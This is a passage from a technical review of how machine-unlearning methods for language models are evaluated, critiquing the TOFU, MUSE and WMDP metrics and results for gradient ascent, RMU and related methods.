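Model utility covers the three groups of questions outside the forget set and takes three measurements on each. The first is the probability of the correct answer. For the invented authors this is the per-token probability, and for real authors and world facts it is the correct answer's share of the probability across a list of options. The second is ROUGE-L recall. The third is $\max(0, 1 - R)$, which is high when the model prefers the truth. The nine numbers $x_1, \dots, x_9$ then go into a harmonic mean:

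$$\text{model utility} = \frac{9}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_9}}$$

Maini and colleagues chose this mean so that eight good scores could not hide one terrible one. Suppose that eight of the scores are 0.80 and the ninth gets steadily worse:

| Ninth score | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
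| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the small score contributes 1/0.01 = 100 to the denominator and the other eight together contribute 10. The harmonic mean of nine numbers cannot exceed nine times the smallest, so one score of zero makes the utility zero.

A utility near zero therefore shows that at least one of the nine abilities has failed, but the other eight may be intact. The utility to aim for is also below 1. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.62 for both the chat version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on all the authors and its retrained reference. All nine scores come from short factual questions, so a model could lose its ability to write code or follow a long argument and still keep its utility.

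### The original baselines

Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent and three other methods. Gradient difference adds the ordinary prediction loss on retained examples, and KL minimisation penalises changes in the model's predictions on those examples. Preference optimisation trains the model to answer forget questions with one of 100 versions of "I don't know" while continuing to train it on retained examples. Each method ran for five epochs with AdamW, batches of 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which rose to its full value during the first epoch. A rate of $10^{-6}$ barely changed the weights. The methods that used retained data drew one retained example for each forget example, to keep computation proportional to the size of the forget set.

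On the plot, each run starts at the bottom right, with high utility and almost no forgetting. The retrained reference sits at the top right, so a perfect method would move straight up. Most runs move up and to the left, gaining forget quality as they lose utility.

With the 1% forget set, the paths were almost vertical, but none reached the forget-quality threshold of 0.05. Every Phi model stayed below 0.001, and no Llama model got above 0.01. This is probably due in part to how little the models were trained, since a five-epoch run had at most ten updates at 1%, compared with about 60 at 10%. Doubling the number of epochs did not get any method past the threshold on Phi. But Ji and colleagues, who also trained for ten epochs, report a forget quality of 0.40 for gradient ascent at its best epoch on Llama-2-7B-chat, so the method can pass the threshold at 1%.

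With larger forget sets, the models reached high forget quality only after they had become useless. At 5%, several final checkpoints, including some from gradient ascent, scored well on forget quality but had low utility. Some models began to produce gibberish on all four groups of questions after only two epochs, even when the method had access to retained data. When asked about an author's future plans, a Llama model trained with KL minimisation began a plausible sentence and then kept repeating the word "running".

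When gradient difference was used to remove 5% of the authors from Llama, the damage was uneven before it became total. ROUGE fell steeply on both the forgotten and the retained invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. This may be because questions about the retained invented authors most resemble the forget set. A test of general knowledge alone would have missed most of the early damage in this run.

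Gradient difference and preference optimisation also produced zigzag paths on Llama. Utility first dropped sharply as forget quality rose, then recovered as forget quality declined. Where such a run ends up on the plot depends heavily on when the experimenter stopped it.

### How the number of questions changes the score

Take two unlearned models, each with a gap of $D = 0.2$ from its reference. One had to forget 1% of the authors, so the test uses 40 questions:

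$$p \approx 2\exp(-40 \times 0.2^2) = 2e^{-1.6} \approx 0.40$$

The other had to forget 10%. TOFU's usual set-up draws at most 300 questions for the test, which gives

$$p \approx 2\exp(-300 \times 0.2^2) = 2e^{-12} \approx 0.00001$$

The two models differ from their references by the same amount, but the first easily passes the 0.05 threshold and the second misses it by a factor of about 4,000. A model can pass with a gap of up to about 0.30 on 40 questions, but only up to about 0.11 on 300.

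Published scores show the same effect. Maini and colleagues compared the references with three kinds of Llama-2-7B model: the full model before any unlearning, a model with random weights, and the pretrained model, which had not been trained on the invented authors. The table gives their p-values, with the implied gaps in brackets.

| Forget set | Questions | Full model | Random weights | Pretrained only |
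|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.0005 (0.45) | 0.0005 (0.45) | 0.17 (0.25) |
| 5% | 200 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ (0.41) | 3 × 10⁻¹³ (0.38) | 0.03 (0.15) |
| 10% | 300 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ (0.38) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ (0.38) | 0.003 (0.15) |

The full model gets its best score at 1%, where it is furthest from its reference. The pretrained model has the same problem. It passes at 1% with a gap of 0.25 but fails at 5% and 10% with smaller gaps of 0.15. Its failures also show that the test result depends on more than knowledge of the forgotten authors. The pretrained model was never trained on those authors, but unlike the reference, it was also never trained on TOFU's style of question and answer.

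Ji and colleagues' results for gradient ascent seem to get worse as the forget set grows. The researchers report each method at the epoch with its highest forget quality. ROUGE scores are percentages, and the implied gaps assume the same numbers of questions as above.

| Forget set | Forget quality | Implied gap | ROUGE on forget set (reference) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 34.4 (37.6) | 0.52 |
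| 5% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 24.4 (39.3) | 0.37 |
| 10% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.27 | 0.0 (39.8) | 0.00 |

As the forget set grows from 1% to 5%, forget quality falls to an eighth of its value, even though the gap between the model and its reference, which underlies the score, shrinks. At 10% the gap nearly doubles, so the drop in forget quality there reflects a real move away from the reference. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, also found forget quality near zero for gradient ascent at 10%, on both Llama-2-7B-chat and the newer Llama-3.2-3B.

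Small forget sets make the score coarse as well as lenient. With 40 questions, the gap can only be a multiple of 1/40. Gaps of 7/40, 8/40 and 9/40 give p-values of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.27, and these three values appear repeatedly in the 1% results of Ji and colleagues. Gradient ascent scored 0.40 there and gradient difference scored 0.27, so their gaps differ by one question.

Reporting the gap next to the p-value would help, but the gap also depends on sample size. Two independent samples of 40 from the same distribution differ by about 0.19 on average by chance, and two samples of 300 by about 0.07. A gap of 0.2 is therefore unremarkable at 1% but strong evidence of a difference at 10%. A reader cannot use p-values to rank a method tested at 1% against another tested at 10%.

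### What collapse does to forget quality

A collapse shows up in forget quality but not in forget-set accuracy, because forget quality measures distance from the reference model in either direction. In the 10% run of Ji and colleagues, the model's answers shared no words with the true ones. By accuracy alone, this would be perfect forgetting, but the forget-quality p-value of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ correctly distinguishes the model from the reference.

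A run can still reach a high forget quality before the model collapses. In an invented example, the reference model's truth ratios are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.3. The full model knows the answers, so its ratios are lower, spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.0. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between the two distributions is 0.375. Suppose ascent raises every ratio by the same amount. After a rise of 0.3, the distributions coincide and forget quality is close to 1. After another 0.3, the gap is 0.375 again, and with 300 questions forget quality, which is the test's p-value, falls back to about $10^{-18}$. Real runs also change the spread of the ratios, but forget quality rose and fell in the same way in the 2024 ascent runs on TOFU.

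A model at the top of that curve may still be damaged, because the truth ratio cancels any loss that reduces the probabilities of true and false answers by the same factor. If ascent lowers the per-token probability of the true answer from 0.40 to 0.0004 and that of the false answers from 0.36 to 0.00036, the ratio is still 0.9. The model would almost never produce any of these answers, and the ratio would not take into account what it produced instead.

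Maini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Models that output gibberish, and even random models, may give similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers and so match the reference's truth ratios. They answer that such models have very low utility, which shows on the plot's other axis. They even list a high p-value for a random model among the properties they expect of the test.

The paper's own results contradict that expectation. In the first table above, the random model scores about as badly as the full model at every size, because matching an average is easier than matching a distribution. If a model gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability, all its truth ratios would be exactly 1. At least half of the reference's ratios must lie on one side of 1, so the gap would be at least 0.5, and a gap of 0.5 gives a p-value of about $10^{-32}$ with 300 questions. The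 random model's gap of 0.38 is smaller because random weights do not produce perfectly even probabilities. Broken models are therefore less likely to pass than the paper suggests, though one whose ratios happen to have the right distribution still could.

Differences between low forget-quality scores are also an unreliable measure of partial forgetting. In the 10% run, the score rose from 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the full model to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ after it collapsed. Papers often plot these scores on a logarithmic axis, where the collapse looks like an improvement of nine orders of magnitude.

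The test misses some changes that are obvious in a model's answers, because it uses only the probabilities the model gives to sentences that GPT-4 wrote in advance. Ji and colleagues trained a model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the true answers about two authors. Its ROUGE on the forget set was 4.1, against 37.6 for the reference model, so the two models' answers were very different. Yet its forget quality was 0.27, well above the threshold.

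### Criticisms of the metric, and some replies

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) object to this dependence on sentences fixed in advance in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. They used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU's authors from Llama-3.1-8B. The base-10 logarithm of forget quality rose from −20.7 to −5.0, yet the model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word, including the titles of an author's books. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score became far worse, which showed that the measured forgetting depended on the choice of wording.

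A defender of TOFU could answer that −5.0 is a p-value of 0.00001, so the model failed the test by a wide margin. The example shows that a rise among failing scores means little, not that a model can wrongly pass. The size of the change is also less reliable than its direction, because the paper gives −31 for the original answers, while the lowest logarithm that two samples of 40 can produce is about −22.7.

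Cho and colleagues propose a replacement called FADE. They sample 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the reference. For each answer, they subtract its log-probability under the other model from its log-probability under the model that generated it. They average these differences for each model and add the two averages. A total of zero means that the models answer alike. They report that on TOFU, existing methods often left the model further from the reference than it had been before unlearning, even as forget quality improved. Because FADE is computed on whole answers, it would detect both refusals and gibberish. However, it still needs a retrained reference, and a large value can mean either that the model remembers too much or that it has collapsed.

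Using a single reference model is another weakness. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues for repeating evaluations with models trained from several random seeds, and includes a small set of TOFU runs on a one-billion-parameter Llama. Maini and colleagues considered a stricter approach from a 2023 competition, which trained and unlearned more than 500 copies of a model, but decided it would take too much compute for language models. They did compare their three reference models on forget questions that none of them had seen, and the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. These high values are reassuring, but they partly result from the test's assumption that the two samples are independent. Both models answer the same questions, which tends to make their ratios more alike. Unlearning results also vary between runs. Ji and colleagues got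 lower scores for one method than its inventors had, and attribute the difference to random seeds. A few extra fine-tuning runs would take far less compute than 500, so compute is a weak reason for using only one reference model.

*DP2Unlearning* (2025) defends the 0.05 threshold as standard statistical practice and says it suits a dataset of 4,000 questions because it avoids excessive sensitivity to small shifts. But under the test's formula, more questions make the test more sensitive at a fixed threshold, and with 4,000 it would reject a gap of little more than 0.03. The forget sets are in any case much smaller than the full dataset.

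Some researchers now use broader scores. *KUDA* (2026) evaluates forgetting on TOFU with "forget efficacy", a summary score that Yuan and colleagues devised as part of a wider set of measurements. The set includes how repetitive the model's output is and how close its answers are in meaning to those it gave before unlearning. Measuring repetition directly catches a failure that the truth ratio can miss, but a summary of several measurements again doesn't show which of them changed.

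Papers use the name "forget quality" for different quantities. *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as one minus the p-value of a test between the forget set and the retain set, both scored on the same unlearned model. A high value then means that the model responds differently to the two sets, and the test involves no retrained reference model. One of the paper's unlearned models scored 1.00 while answering a forget question with a string of opening brackets. Under TOFU's definition, a score of 1.00 would have meant that the test found no difference between the unlearned model and one never trained on the forget set.

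## What do MUSE and WMDP reveal about collapsed models?

Gradient ascent has broken models completely on both MUSE and WMDP, but the damage is easier to see on MUSE, where a collapsed model scores zero on the tests of both forgetting and retained ability. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions with four options, so a collapsed model still gets about 25% of them right by chance, which makes the damage easy to understate. MUSE, unlike WMDP, also provides a retrained reference model for comparison.

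### MUSE's four scores

MUSE has two test cases. In News, a model has to forget roughly 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles while keeping what it learned from other BBC articles. In Books, it has to forget the Harry Potter novels while keeping what it learned from a fan wiki about them. The researchers started from base models that had not seen these texts. They fine-tuned one copy on both the forget and retain sets to serve as the original model, and another on the retain set alone to serve as the retrained reference.

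Verbatim memorisation measures copying. The model $f$ receives the first $l$ tokens of a forget passage $x$, and ROUGE-L compares its continuation with the true one:

$$\text{VerbMem}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_F|}\sum_{x \in D_F} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\; x_{[l+1:]}\big)$$

Unlike TOFU's version of ROUGE-L, this one also lowers the score for words in the model's text that do not match the true text. Knowledge memorisation applies the same comparison to short answers. GPT-4 wrote questions $q$ whose answers $a$ appear word for word in the source text, and the score is the average over a set of such pairs:

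$$\text{KnowMem}(f, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a) \in D} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\; a\big)$$

Utility preservation is this same score on questions about the retain set, $\text{KnowMem}(f, D_R)$, so it measures memory of particular articles or wiki pages, not general ability.

Privacy leakage measures whether an attacker could tell that the forget passages were once in the training data. The attack, Min-K% Prob, looks at the tokens in a passage that the model finds least likely. Lee and colleagues run it on forget passages and on holdout passages, which come from the same source but which no model was trained on. They then compute the AUC, which here is the probability that a random forget passage surprises the model more than a random holdout passage does. Leakage is the relative difference from the reference's AUC, expressed as a percentage:

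$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearned}}) - \text{AUC}(f_{\text{reference}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{reference}})}$$

On News, the reference model's AUC is 0.47, close to chance. The original model's AUC is almost zero because it has memorised the forget articles and assigns them far higher probability than unseen ones. A negative leakage score therefore means that too much memorisation remains, and a positive score means that the model assigns abnormally low probability to the forget passages. Lee and colleagues accept scores from −5 to 5.

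The News results for ascent were as follows.

| Model | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Ascent with a loss on retained text | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |

On Books, plain ascent again scored 0.0 on both kinds of memorisation and on utility, while the reference model scored 14.3, 28.9 and 74.5. Task arithmetic, which had removed toxic output from GPT-2 with little loss of performance, failed in the opposite way on News by leaving the model almost unchanged. It scored 57.2 and 66.2 on the two kinds of memorisation, −99.8 on privacy leakage and 55.8 on utility.

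### Why a score below the reference is not success

The reference model scores well above zero on articles it was not trained on, because any English continuation shares common words with the true one and a model can often guess part of a short answer. An average of 0.0 means that the ascended model's text shared practically no words with the true text on any passage. A model that still wrote English could hardly score this low, though one that wrote nothing would. The zero for verbatim memorisation is therefore a sign of collapse even without the utility score.

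Lee and colleagues do not apply their own standard of matching the reference when they discuss these results. They describe methods that push memorisation below the reference's level as performing exceptionally well, and their table treats lower scores as always better. Under the matching standard, plain ascent over-unlearns, because it falls 20.8 points below the reference on one measure and 33.1 points below it on the other.

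Gradient ascent with a loss on retained text over-unlearns less visibly, because its knowledge score of 31.0 is within sampling error of the reference's 33.1. The over-unlearning shows in its leakage of 108.1, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.98. The model has a higher loss on a random forget article than on a random unseen article 98 times out of 100, so an attacker could use the abnormal loss to identify the articles the developer had tried to remove.

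One checkpoint can also under-unlearn some answers and over-unlearn others. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked unlearning runs on TOFU with a three-billion-parameter Llama. At each position, they computed the free energy of the logits $z_v$, $E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, and plotted $-E$. During ascent with a retain loss, $-E$ first fell as the correct tokens' logits dropped, then rose as other tokens' logits climbed without limit. They interpreted the turn as the change from under-unlearning to over-unlearning. Even the best earlier method they tested made both errors on different answers, so an average close to the reference's can hide them. Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge, however, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the model's probabilities.

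### How a ruined model can look almost private

Plain ascent came close to the reference on only one measure, privacy leakage, where its score of 5.2 is just outside the accepted band. The attack used for this measure compares the probability the model assigns to forget passages with the probability it assigns to unseen ones. A collapsed model assigns extremely low probability to both, so the comparison barely distinguishes them and the AUC drifts towards 0.5.

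With a reference AUC of 0.47, a model that could not distinguish the two kinds of passage at all would score

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.47}{0.47} \approx 6.4\%$$

Ascent's 5.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.494, roughly what one would expect from a model that had learned nothing from any text. An attacker learns nothing about the forget set, but the model is also useless to everyone else. Ascent misses the standard by less than 0.001 of AUC, so that failure means little too.

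According to the paper's abstract, only one of the eight methods tested avoids severe privacy leakage. On News that method can only be plain ascent. The next smallest leakage is 24.4, from a bounded alternative to ascent whose utility was also zero, and the other six methods all lie beyond 95 in one direction or the other. The most private model in the comparison is thus one that cannot answer a question. (A sentence in the paper's discussion gives ascent an AUC above 0.7. That would mean a leakage of at least 49 and doesn't fit the 5.2 in the table.)

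On Books, ascent scored −25.0, which the table labels as under-unlearning, but the baseline is a more likely cause than retained text. If the collapsed model's AUC was 0.5, a score of −25 implies a reference AUC of about 0.67, which would arise if the forget passages were harder to predict than the holdout passages. Lee and colleagues mention that such differences can move the baseline away from 0.5. The bounded alternative also ended with zero utility on Books and scored −24.3, which fits the same explanation. Even the sign of a collapsed model's leakage score may therefore depend on which texts the experimenter chose for comparison.

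### One check per epoch

MUSE's stopping rule is meant to give each method a fair operating point. MUSE measures utility after every epoch and stops the run the first time it is below the reference model's, or after the tenth epoch if it never is. Plain ascent stopped after one epoch on both News and Books.

One epoch is a long time for gradient ascent. Each update in the MUSE paper's timing measurements processes 65,536 tokens. At that rate, an epoch takes about 12 updates on News and 17 on Books, all at the full learning rate of $10^{-5}$. When Zhang and colleagues removed two TOFU authors at the same peak rate, forget quality was highest at the sixth update and then fell drastically. The texts differ, so that number does not carry over directly, but a MUSE run could easily cross the utility threshold at the fourth or fifth update and continue for another eight before the model was evaluated.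 The recorded zeros show that ascent at this setting destroys the model within an epoch, but not what balance of forgetting and utility it reached on the way.

The threshold also has problems. On News, the original model's utility is only 0.2 points above the reference's, and the 95% confidence interval around each is more than nine points wide, so a run could end by chance. On Books, the original model's utility is 66.9, already below the reference's 74.5, so the stopping condition is met before unlearning begins. Applied strictly, the rule would end nearly every run after the first epoch.

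The reported checkpoints do not fit that reading. For ascent with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions on retained text, the paper lists the fifth epoch on Books, with a utility of 37.2. The rule allows this only if utility stayed at or above 74.5 for four epochs and then halved in the fifth. The penalty pulls the model back towards its original predictions, so there is no reason to expect utility above the original model's 66.9. Either the team chose some checkpoints in another way or the description of the rule is incomplete. Either way, the results table compares methods at very different unlearning strengths.

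### Larger and repeated requests

Lee and colleagues also enlarged the News forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens and measured utility at four sizes. In a separate experiment, they split the enlarged set into four parts and had the model forget them one after another, to simulate requests arriving over time. They tested gradient ascent and its bounded alternative, each with and without retain terms. Utility declined as the forget set grew, and it tended to decline further with each new request.

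Plain ascent's utility was already zero after 0.8 million tokens, so it had little room to fall further. For the other methods, the size experiment changes both the amount of text and the number of updates. An epoch over 3.3 million tokens takes about 50 updates instead of 12, so the larger request also means much stronger unlearning between utility checks. Holding the number of updates fixed would show how much of the decline comes from the amount of text.

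The results on repeated requests are compatible with Jang and colleagues' finding that forgetting 128 short passages in four groups avoided nearly all the damage of forgetting them all at once. Each of those groups was small enough to forget without the model collapsing, but each of MUSE's four requests is as large as the News forget set, which ruined the model in a single epoch.

### WMDP's questions

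WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for hazardous knowledge rather than private or copyrighted text. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Subject experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions are a "proxy" because they avoid the most dangerous material and cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it.

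WMDP leaves out 122 biosecurity questions that were judged too sensitive to publish. One model had similar accuracy on these and on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public set as a stand-in for the withheld one.

WMDP's forget set consists of research papers and web passages on the same topics as its questions. Unlike TOFU's forget sets, it does not include the questions themselves, so a method has to generalise from these texts to unseen questions. Li and colleagues tried to remove only the biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

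WMDP measured retained ability with MMLU and MT-Bench. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In MT-Bench, the model holds a set of conversations and GPT-4 grades its replies on a scale from 1 to 10. To score a multiple-choice question, the experimenter compares the logits of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

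### RMU: scrambling activations

Li and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It does not raise the prediction loss at all. Instead it changes the model's activations, the vectors that the network computes for each token as the text passes through its layers. Let $M(t)$ be the activation vector for token $t$ at a chosen layer, and $M_0(t)$ the same vector in the original model. RMU picks a random direction $u$ of length one, keeps it fixed, and minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where

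$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

The forget loss pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector $c\,u$, while the retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text (Wikipedia articles) where they were. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, the team applied the loss at the seventh layer and adjusted only layers five to seven, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$.

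Unlike the gradient-ascent objective, this forget loss has a minimum. When the activations reach $c\,u$, the loss and its gradient are both zero. An earlier version of the method steered the activations in the direction of a novice's knowledge, but further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered. The method worked because it made the activation vectors unusually long, which apparently stops the later layers from processing them.

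RMU still produces gibberish, but only on the forget topics. The WMDP team gave Yi-34B, a larger open model, one biosecurity and one cybersecurity prompt, and used an automated attack to search for added text that would make it answer. The original model answered within 50 steps of the search, while the RMU version was still producing strings of meaningless words after 2,500. A model that had never learned the material would more likely give a fluent wrong answer, so by MUSE's standard RMU over-unlearns too.

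Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the unlearned model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which the team took as evidence that RMU had done more than hide the knowledge. But further training on the cybersecurity texts restored the model's accuracy on that subject.

### Correcting the scores for chance

The WMDP paper compares RMU with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU, the baseline built on gradient ascent, combines ascent on the forget texts with a term that trains the model to give unrelated answers and another that preserves its behaviour on ordinary text. SCRUB is similar, but it increases the divergence between the new and original models' predictions on the forget texts. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. All accuracies are percentages.

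| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Chemistry (not targeted) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

These figures are hard to compare directly, because 25% on any of the multiple-choice tests means no knowledge at all. Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then $25 + 75k$, so only the part above 25 reflects knowledge. The share of that knowledge lost in unlearning is

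$$\text{share lost} = \frac{a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}} - 25}$$

For LLMU on biosecurity, this is $(63.7 - 59.5)/(63.7 - 25)$, or 11%. On MMLU it is $(58.1 - 44.7)/(58.1 - 25)$, or 40%.

| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 11% | 24% | 21% | 40% |
| SCRUB | 51% | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| SSD | 35% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| RMU | 84% | 83% | 0% | 3% |

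The ascent baseline was supposed to forget biosecurity knowledge, but it lost a share of its general knowledge almost four times as large. Chemistry serves as an unplanned control because nobody tried to remove it. LLMU and SCRUB lost about as much chemistry knowledge as cybersecurity knowledge, and SSD lost more chemistry than cybersecurity. Their lower cybersecurity scores are therefore little evidence of targeted forgetting. SCRUB does look selective on biosecurity, where it lost twice as much as on MMLU.

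LLMU scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest grade the judge can give, so the model could no longer hold a conversation. Yet it kept 60% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU. A model can still rank four answer letters correctly at one position after it has lost the ability to write a sentence. Jang and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their smallest model. A benchmark that tests retained ability only through multiple-choice questions can therefore miss the collapse of a model's writing.

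The comparison puts LLMU at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues searched over learning rates from $10^{-4}$ to $5 \times 10^{-3}$ and runs of 500 to 1,000 steps. These rates are less extreme than they look, because the team trained a small set of added weights and used batches of two. But they also replaced LLMU's original stopping rule, which ends the run when the forget loss reaches a set maximum, with a fixed number of steps. Because LLMU's loss has no upper limit, this change removed the main protection against collapse.

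RMU looks far better, but its overall MMLU average barely reflects large losses in virology and computer security, which are only two of 57 subjects. Accuracy on virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, a loss of 97% of the part above chance. That is a larger share than RMU removed from the biosecurity questions themselves. Accuracy on computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%, or half of the part above chance, while college biology lost only 11%. Li and colleagues say that the method removes too much introductory material.

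### Results from 2026

Plain ascent was missing from the original comparison. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the biosecurity results. The paper also introduces SAGO, an addition to ascent with a retain loss that ignores the forgetting update for any weight where it would work against the retain loss.

| Method | Biosecurity | MMLU | Share lost, biosecurity | Share lost, MMLU |
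|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 59.8 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 101% | 101% |
| Ascent with retain loss | 24.7 | 25.1 | 101% | 100% |
| RMU | 28.0 | 50.1 | 92% | 28% |
| Ascent with retain loss and SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 97% | 16% |

Shares slightly above 100% are noise, since guessing on 1,273 questions varies by about 1.2 points either way. Ascent kept no measurable MMLU ability, though without the correction for guessing it would appear to keep 41% of the original model's score (24.7 against 59.8). Adding a retain loss did not help on biosecurity, but on cybersecurity the same combination brought accuracy down to 24.7% and lost only 12% of the above-chance part of the MMLU score. A method that collapses on one forget set may therefore behave differently on another.

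Xiao and colleagues report that adding SAGO to another unlearning method raises the recovery of MMLU performance from 44.6% to 96.0%. These figures aren't corrected for chance, and the lower one comes from a model with 26.7% accuracy, only 1.7 points above chance. With the correction, recovery rises from 5% to 93%. The improvement is larger than the abstract claims, but the uncorrected 44.6% makes a ruined model look as if it had kept nearly half its ability.

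RMU lost 28% of above-chance MMLU accuracy here and 3% in the original paper. The starting scores are similar, so the settings are a likely cause of the difference.

Recent papers mostly report the multiple-choice scores and omit the conversation test. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* lists only MMLU as a measure of retained ability on WMDP. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026), which still uses Zephyr-7B, also evaluates WMDP by accuracy on the two multiple-choice tests. If Li and colleagues had omitted the conversation test, LLMU would have looked moderately damaged instead of unusable.

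*UnlearningSoup* also merges MUSE's two memorisation scores into a single number:

$$\text{MemQ} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{VerbMem}^2 + \text{KnowMem}^2}{2}}$$

The formula doesn't compare a model with the retrained reference. On News, the reference scores 27.6, while the gradient-ascent model from the MUSE paper scores 0, the best possible score. Anyone who ranks methods by this number also has to consider the utility score, and even then models can score better by over-unlearning.

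### What remains undecidable without a reference

WMDP's hazardous knowledge comes from ordinary pretraining. *ICCU* (2026) explains that researchers therefore apply unlearning to an off-the-shelf model, without first fine-tuning it on the forget set. With no fine-tuning stage to repeat, building a retrained reference would take a lot of compute, so they aim for 25% accuracy, which is chance level, instead.

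Such a reference would not necessarily score 25%, because a model with a sound knowledge of general biology could rule out some wrong options without any hazardous knowledge. *SHRED* (2026) searched the supplied forget texts for the longer keywords from each correct answer. It found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biosecurity questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. It concludes that a substantial share of the questions depends on knowledge from outside those texts. However, the search can also miss answers that the texts did teach, because an answer made up of short terms or numbers has no keyword to find.

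If that conclusion is right, a model pretrained without these texts would still answer many of the questions correctly, so driving accuracy down to 25% would remove more than the texts had contributed. The same WMDP score would then satisfy a developer who wants the whole capability gone but count as a failure under the definition of exact unlearning.

RMU's remaining accuracy on biosecurity is just as ambiguous. It is 31.2%, about five standard errors above chance, which is too far to be luck. The excess could come from hazardous knowledge that the method failed to remove, or from general reasoning that a perfectly filtered model would also have.

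The virology result has the same problem in reverse. Li and colleagues count the drop to 25.9% as damage because they class introductory virology as knowledge worth keeping. It is reasonable to want a useful model to know this material, but a model that had never read the hazardous papers might also know less virology. If such a model scored 50% on those questions, nearly all of RMU's loss would be collateral damage, whereas a score of 30% would mean that faithful unlearning requires most of the loss.

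## Do retain terms and bounded losses make forgetting selective?

Retain terms and bounded losses both reduce the damage that gradient ascent does, and the best early results on TOFU came from using them together. A retain term penalises the model for getting worse on text it should still handle well. A bounded loss shrinks the gradient on an answer as the model becomes less likely to give it. But neither contains any information about how a model retrained without the forgotten data would behave, so the experimenter still has to choose an unlearning strength. Some of the gains reported for newer methods hold over a range of strengths, while others have been shown at only one.

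### Two kinds of retain term

The simplest retain term is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set $D_R$, added to the ascent objective with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{GA}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_R}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The alternative keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model, $p_0$. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical:

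$$L(\theta) = L_{GA}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_R}\left[D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The prediction loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, while the KL term keeps the probabilities of all tokens close to the original model's, including those behind its mistakes.

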